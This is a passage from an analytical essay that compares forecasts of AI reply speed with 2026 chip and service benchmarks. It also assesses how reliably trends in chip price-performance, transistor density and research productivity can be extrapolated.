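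In his footnote, Amodei writes that larger models have made AI slower and better chips have made it faster, and that the two effects had "roughly canceled out" by 2024. This still looks about right for ordinary services. A preview of GPT-4 generated 20 to 50 tokens a second around the end of 2023, and the best models of spring 2026 generated 30 to 60.

These arguments share an assumption that companies will keep using GPUs in the usual way and put most of their gains into larger models and cheaper tokens. This described the industry well until about 2025.

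### What had come true by late 2026

Ordinary services reached Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 by spring 2026, when their measured speeds were 30 to 60 tokens a second, or about 4 to 7 times human speed on his scale. Speeds could still fall if the models of 2030 are much larger, but so far his forecast has been close, if anything a little low.

Steinhardt's 125x is 1,040 tokens a second. OpenAI says its fast service for GPT-5.6 Sol reaches at most 750, and Cerebras reports 981 for Kimi K2.6. These speeds are close to his figure, but OpenAI got there by moving the model to different hardware, not by trading throughput for speed on the same chips. His claim that such speed would cost 5 times as much per token remains untested.

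More than a year before the end of 2027, the fast service already exceeds the 430 tokens a second in Dean's table and the 650 implied by his summary, though not the 1,350 of his fastest setting. But Dean was forecasting an average speed across 600,000 copies of a superintelligent researcher, while the service runs GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, and is available only to selected customers in a preview. It runs on specialised chips, as he expected.

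The number of copies looks easier to reach than the speed. Dean's table implies about 260 million tokens a second in total. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second with prompts of similar length, though for a smaller model and a minimum of only 35 tokens a second per user.

Whether Amodei's range has come true depends on whether AI is compared with human typing or human thought. Ordinary services run at 11 to 22 times the speed of an advanced typist, but at only 2 to 5 times the rate of thought. The fast service runs at 58 times the rate of thought, which is within his range. No model of frontier size has come close to "hundreds of times" the rate of thought, which would require at least 2,600 tokens a second.

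The GPU trend has held for conventional services. By Cerebras' comparison, the fastest GPU service for Kimi K2.6 generates about 146 tokens a second, less than the maximum of 215 that Epoch AI calculated for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. TileRT reaches 500 tokens a second with GLM-5 on eight B200s, well above what a 25% gain from one more GPU generation would give. But the trend is for a fixed cost per token, so TileRT's speed would contradict it only if its tokens cost no more, and there are no comparable prices to check this.

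Small models have passed every number in the table. Gemma 4 31B runs at 3,431 tokens a second on Groq 3 LPX, and Llama 3.1 8B runs at about 16,000 on Taalas' chip. These results are evidence of what the hardware allows, but they don't fulfill the forecasts, none of which was about models this small.

### Chips planned for 2027 and 2028

In March 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027. It planned to put four dies in each package instead of two, and 144 packages in each rack instead of 72. The rack's total memory bandwidth would be 4.6 petabytes a second, or 32 terabytes a second per package. The last column applies the cube-root rule for bandwidth from Epoch AI's formula.

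| Chip | Due | Memory bandwidth per package (TB/s) | Packages in a rack | Maximum reply speed if hop time stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2024 | 8 | 72 | 1x |
| Rubin | 2026 | 19.2 | 72 | 1.3x |
| Rubin Ultra, as announced in 2025 | 2027 | 32 | 144 | 1.6x |

Nvidia has announced 8 TB a second of memory bandwidth per die for Rubin Ultra, less than Rubin now has, so it may well raise the figure. Memory has already improved faster than Dean expected. He forecast 19.2 TB a second for a Rubin Ultra with 12 stacks of HBM in 2027, and the ordinary Rubin reached that in 2026 with eight stacks. Rubin's arithmetic is slower than he forecast, at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second instead of 6,000.

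Nvidia's 2025 roadmap listed a generation called Feynman for 2028, with "next-generation HBM" but no bandwidth figure. Stacking DRAM on the processor, as Cerebras plans to do in its CS-6, could provide a larger jump in bandwidth.

None of these plans includes a figure for hop time. A rack with 144 packages would let more chips share a model without sending messages between racks, which would avoid some of the slowest hops but wouldn't shorten the others. Groq's hop time of 350 nanoseconds is evidence that shorter hops are possible. Light travels two metres of optical fibre in about 10 nanoseconds, so most of the delay comes from the circuits and software at each end.

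### Five times the bandwidth

Suppose that by about 2028 a GPU reads its memory five times as fast as the B200, at 40 TB a second. That is somewhat more than Nvidia announced for Rubin Ultra. In the main term of Epoch AI's formula, speed is proportional to

(memory bandwidth)^(1/3) / (hop time)^(2/3).

Five times the bandwidth makes a reply 5^(1/3), or 1.7, times as fast. Halving the hop time makes it another 2^(2/3), or 1.6, times as fast, for a total of 2.7. If the hop time instead falls to a fifth, the reply is five times as fast, because everything in the formula takes a fifth as long.

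The table applies these gains to the fastest GPU service for Kimi K2.6, at 146 tokens a second, and to an ordinary service at 50.

| Hop time | Gain | From 146 tokens a second | From 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.7x | 250 (19x human speed) | 85 (7x) |
| Halved | 2.7x | 400 (30x) | 135 (10x) |
| A fifth | 5x | 730 (56x) | 250 (19x) |

The middle row seems the most reasonable guess for hardware alone, since Groq's links already take less than half the one microsecond assumed in the formula. But the formula leaves out startup delays. If these stayed at the 3.5 milliseconds per token of Llama 3 70B on H100s, five times the bandwidth would raise that model's maximum speed only from 130 to 176 tokens a second. If each hop also took a fifth of the time, the maximum would still be only 232. Better software could make the gain larger than in the table by removing delays that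 are still included in the 146.

Even in the last row, a GPU service only reaches about the speed that OpenAI already advertises on Cerebras' wafers. The projection doesn't apply to the wafers, because they spend so little of their time reading memory.

### What a hundredfold gain would need

A hundred times the speed of an ordinary frontier service is about 5,000 tokens a second, or 385 times human speed. By the formula's main term, reaching that speed would require a millionfold rise in bandwidth if nothing else changed, or a thousandfold fall in hop time, to one nanosecond, the time light takes to travel 30 centimetres. No GPU roadmap includes improvements of that size.

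Specialised chips have already provided much of the speedup. OpenAI's fast service is up to 14 times as fast as its standard one, which leaves a factor of about 7. Cerebras is aiming for 5,000 tokens a second from its next system in 2027, which would be enough. Doubling the clock speed, doubling the number of tokens per pass and cutting the exchanges enough to add a further 50% to the speed would together give a factor of 6. The service would gain the full factor only if it doesn't already use any of these methods, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses speculative decoding.

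Reaching a hundred times the speed of the fast service is a much harder goal. At 75,000 tokens a second, each token would take 13 microseconds. A model with 60 layers and four exchanges per layer would have 56 nanoseconds for each exchange, even if nothing else took time. If each pass produced 20 tokens, as DiffusionGemma's do on average, a pass could take 267 microseconds, slightly less than Gemma 4 31B needs per token on Groq 3 LPX. A frontier model would then have to run about as fast as a 31-billion-parameter model does now, and write in blocks without DiffusionGemma's loss of quality. Gwern also lists entirely different hardware, such as chips that compute with light, and argues that no law of nature makes human thought a speed limit. That is true, but it doesn't establish when such chips could run a large model.

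A hundredfold speedup is much easier to reach if ability stays fixed while the model shrinks. If a model the size of Gemma 4 31B someday matches the frontier models of 2026, it could run at 3,431 tokens a second on existing hardware, almost 70 times as fast as those models ordinarily run. By then the best models will probably be larger. Quadrupling a dense model's parameters roughly halves its maximum speed, so frontier models will get a hundredfold speedup only if developers use less of each hardware gain to make models larger.

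## How far trends in computing can be extrapolated

Any forecast based on a growth rate assumes that the rate will hold. Researchers test this assumption by hindcasting, which means picking a past date, making a forecast using only earlier data, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

### Forecasting the past

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six formulas would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers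 dropped it.

Even the good formulas left large errors. When Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009, they expected to be off by a factor of about two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

They had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which treats an unusually cheap year as a temporary departure from the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead:

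log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock.

In this model a shock is permanent, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended. The forecast takes the latest cost and extends it at the average rate of change. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, m the number of yearly changes in the record and h the number of years ahead, then

variance of the forecast error = K² × (h + h²/m).

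In the sum h + h²/m, h is the number of years ahead being forecast and m is the length of the past record in years. The h term comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the true average rate. The h²/m term comes from not knowing that rate. For a forecast ten years ahead, the sum is 30 with a five-year record and 15 with a 20-year record, and it stays above 10 however long the record is.

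Farmer and Lafond tested this formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are correlated from year to year, so a good year tends to follow another. Adding this correlation to the model made it fit. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, although a single value matched the errors at all 20 horizons.

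The next table uses the corrected formula to forecast how much more a dollar would buy in each of their three longest-studied computing technologies. Each forecast starts where that technology's record ends and has an approximate 90% range.

| Technology | Years of data | Growth per year | K | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 65% | 0.24 | 4.5x (1.8x to 11x) | 150x (22x to 980x) |
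| DRAM | 37 | 57% | 0.38 | 3.9x (0.9x to 16x) | 90x (4.5x to 1,800x) |
| Hard disks | 20 | 79% | 0.32 | 5.7x (1.7x to 20x) | 330x (21x to 5,200x) |

Trends in computing are some of the steadiest exponential trends on record, but the high end of a ten-year forecast for transistors is still more than 40 times the low end. Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks.

The hindcasts may make forecasting look a little easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that showed no clear improvement over their whole record. A forecaster with only part of the record couldn't have known to exclude them. Farmer and Lafond also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast when predicting more than 11 years ahead. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), however, describes a comparison in which every method predicted slower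 falls in cost than occurred.

### What 49% a year implies

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 49% each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Compounding these rates gives 3.3 times as much performance per dollar after three years (range 2.5 to 4.6) and 54 times as much after ten years (range 22 to 159).

That range covers only uncertainty about the average rate from 2023 to 2025, and assumes that the same rate continues without shocks. Including shocks in the random walk requires a value of K for AI chips. Farmer and Lafond's relation between growth and volatility suggests about 0.32. As a rough check, Epoch AI reports that a dollar spent in 2024 bought 23% more performance than in 2023, and a dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more than in 2024. The standard deviation of those two changes, in logarithms, is 0.31.

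| What the range includes | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate | 2.5x to 4.6x | 22x to 159x |
| Random shocks, as if the record were 15 years long | 1.2x to 9x | 6x to 460x |
| Random shocks, with the actual record of 2.75 years | 0.9x to 12x | 1.5x to 1,900x |

The last row is too pessimistic, because people knew a good deal about GPU prices before 2023. The middle row is more reasonable, though accounting for the tendency of shocks to come in runs would widen its range by about a third on a logarithmic scale. The longer record also points to a lower central estimate. At the 33% annual improvement that Epoch AI found for 2006 to 2021, the gain over ten years would be 17-fold instead of 54-fold.

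The choice of measure can affect an extrapolation as much as the shocks can. Earlier studies that Epoch AI reviewed in 2022 estimated doubling times for price-performance of 1.5 to 4.4 years, depending on the processors and number formats they counted. Over ten years, the shortest doubling time gives a 100-fold gain and the longest a 5-fold gain. In 2022, Epoch AI also wrote that a doubling time under two years was implausible given its data. Its 2026 estimate, which uses a different measure, is 1.7 years.

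A trend can also break, as the one in clock speeds did. The data on the 53 technologies include several breaks, and Farmer and Lafond's error estimates take them into account, so a break is not a reason to ignore the method. But the pooled errors can't be used to predict which technology will break next. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* discusses S-curves as an alternative to a steady exponential, with growth slowing as each phase of a technology matures. That resembles the recent history of AI chips, whose performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024 and then improved quickly.

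A trend can also continue but stop mattering. Price-performance could improve 54-fold in ten years while fast AI replies stay expensive, because memory bandwidth per dollar would only double at its long-run growth rate of about 8% a year.

### Transistors near their limit

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, estimated in 2022 when GPUs would stop getting faster. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs and attributes nearly all past progress to transistor size and the number of cores (the basic arithmetic units). In the forecast, transistors keep shrinking until they reach a physical limit, mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Designers can then still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each one, until that number can't be reduced any further. The median dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033. Performance would then level off at between 10^14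 and 10^15 32-bit operations a second.

By Nvidia's specifications, the Rubin GPU of 2026 does 1.3 × 10^14 operations a second, already inside that band. It reaches this speed by using two dies, each of which does 6.5 × 10^13, slightly less than the single die of the H100 in 2022.

This apparent early plateau happened because Nvidia used the new transistors for other things, not because of physical limits. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. If its clock runs at about 2 GHz, like the H100's, it has roughly 32,500 ordinary arithmetic units, or about 10 million transistors for each. The number of transistors per unit was forecast to fall towards the historical minimum for machine-learning GPUs, 2.4 million, or even lower. It rose because so much of the chip now consists of matrix units, which the forecast left out.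 These do 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, four times the top of the predicted band. The forecast may turn out right about 32-bit arithmetic, but it is already wrong about how much arithmetic a GPU can do for AI.

The plans of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, are better evidence about transistors. TSMC expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to fit just over 20% more logic into the same area as N2, which it planned to start producing in volume in 2025. That is about 6% a year, compared with 41% a year if density doubled every two years. The names refer to 1.4 and 2 nanometres, but these are not real dimensions. If they were, density would double between N2 and A14. A13, planned for 2029, shrinks the chip by another 6%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*.

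TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that volume production of A16, the process between N2 and A14, has slipped from 2026 to 2027. TSMC (2026) promises only 2 to 3% more density from N2U, a cheaper update of N2 planned for 2028.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that transistors would shrink at the old pace until they reached a limit around 2030. The roadmap suggests that the slowdown has already begun and is gradual. Energy efficiency is improving faster than density. A14 needs up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, so operations per unit of energy rise by up to 13% a year.

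### More researchers for every doubling

Chip density kept doubling for decades partly because the industry hired more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the study, covered in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), found that research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep density growing at a constant rate. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate of density would halve in about ten years.

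This evidence bears on Yudkowsky's argument that AIs which design chips could double their own speed ever more quickly. A 6.8% annual fall in research productivity makes each two-year doubling about 15% harder than the last, but researchers who think twice as fast after every doubling would still finish each one sooner. The first doubling would take two years, the second 1.15, and the whole infinite series less than five. If ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate, that alone wouldn't stop the acceleration, but the time needed to build factories and run experiments would.

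The historical record covers decades when transistor density still doubled on schedule. If density grows 6% a year, doubling it takes more than 11 years. If the industry employs at least as many researchers as before, the next doubling will take more than five times the effort of one that took two years. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, progress slows rather than accelerates if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the one before.

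### Gains that a designer can make only once

Much of the growth in AI chips' arithmetic speed has come from shorter number formats. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin list 4,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 17,500 trillion with 8-bit and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit, all without sparsity. They also show that the advertised 50,000 trillion includes sparsity. A company that moves from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic on this chip gets almost nine times as many operations, but it can make that move only once.

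Epoch AI's price-performance measure, which counts bit-operations, cancels only part of this effect for Rubin. The chip does 2.2 times as many bit-operations at 4 or 8 bits as at 16 bits, because Nvidia gave more of the silicon to short formats. The choice of format could therefore determine whether the trend appears to continue. At 49% growth a year, price-performance must rise by a factor of 2.2 over two years. Rubin does 3.5 times as many bit-operations as the B200 at 4 bits, so it would stay on trend even if it cost about 60% more. At 16 bits it is only 1.8 times as fast, so it would have to cost 18% less.

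Brian, a sceptic who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after GPT-4 came out, made a similar argument about specialised chips and hand-tuned software. He argued that engineers can remove the waste of a general-purpose design only once, and that only small improvements are left after that. He thought hand-tuned software for GPUs had already run out of easy gains. TileRT's rewritten software, which tripled the speed of a single reply in 2026, is evidence against this. He is right that each source of waste can be removed only once, but nobody has a way to count how many are left.

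### Power and factories

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that exponential growth in AI computing can continue until 2030, and lists shortages of chips and electricity among the most likely reasons it might not. It forecasts that the total capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year, and AI's energy use 1.6-fold.

To sustain these rates together, each unit of energy must do about 44% more arithmetic every year. Better transistors would supply 13% at TSMC's rate of improvement, and shorter number formats, packaging and chip design would have to provide the rest. If those three stopped improving and energy use grew as planned, capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, or 19-fold over five years instead of 64-fold.

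According to Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre can power 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the data centre's equipment. At that rate, the 375,000 Rubin GPUs needed to match the memory bandwidth in Dean's forecast for 2027 would draw about 940 megawatts.

A shortage of power or factory space limits how many AIs can run and keeps chip prices high. It doesn't slow a chip that is already running, so it affects the speed of a single reply only by making small batches, which give faster replies, more expensive. Delays between chips can also limit total computing. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* describes a "latency wall" for training. Larger models need more steps in sequence, and developers can process only so much data in parallel before the extra data stops helping, which limits how much computing a training run of a given length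 can use.

### What could make progress faster

Specialised chips are the best evidence that progress can be faster than the trend. OpenAI's move to Cerebras hardware made a frontier model up to 14 times as fast, which could not have been predicted by extrapolating from GPUs, whose serial speed has tended to rise by about 25% per generation. But that gain came from switching to a different kind of hardware, and the next improvement has to come from better wafers.

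Nvidia's claims for Rubin need similar care. The company projects that a Rubin rack will produce tokens at a tenth of the cost of a GB200 rack, and that adding Groq's chips will raise throughput per megawatt by up to 35 times for models with a trillion parameters or more. Rubin has 3.5 times the B200's 4-bit arithmetic throughput and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, so most buyers will probably save less than tenfold. Nvidia says the comparison is for "highly interactive" services. At the high speeds these services need, the older rack has to use small batches, which makes its tokens unusually expensive and the new rack's advantage unusually large.

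Wright's law also gives a reason to expect faster progress. If cost depends on how much the industry has made, it should fall faster during a production boom. Nagy and colleagues couldn't test this well because production in their data nearly always grew at a steady rate. AI chips provide a better test. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on them rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Yet price-performance didn't improve clearly faster than it had for earlier machine-learning GPUs. High profit margins may be hiding an acceleration, and AI chips also share factories and methods with other chips, whose production grew less. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them does little to reduce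 the error.

The largest possible acceleration would come from AI that designs chips. Dean's forecast relies on it, and *AI in 2030* lists automated research as something that could push progress above the trend. It also forecasts that the digital parts of research will advance much more than the physical parts by 2030. Chip design is mostly digital work, but making chips is not. TSMC announced its A14 process three years before the planned production date and has now set out its processes through 2029, so an AI that designs chips in 2027 will have to use the transistors those processes provide.

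By a rough calculation, design and everything else besides transistor density account for about 85% of the growth in price-performance, measured in logarithms. The calculation assumes that price-performance grows 49% a year and that density contributes 6%, which generously supposes that a wafer of the newer process costs no more. If AI doubled the pace of the other gains while density kept growing at 6%, price-performance would grow about 109% a year, or 9-fold in three years. If the other gains ran out, only the 6% would remain, or 1.2-fold in three years. The random walk gives almost the same range, although it uses no information about transistors or AI.
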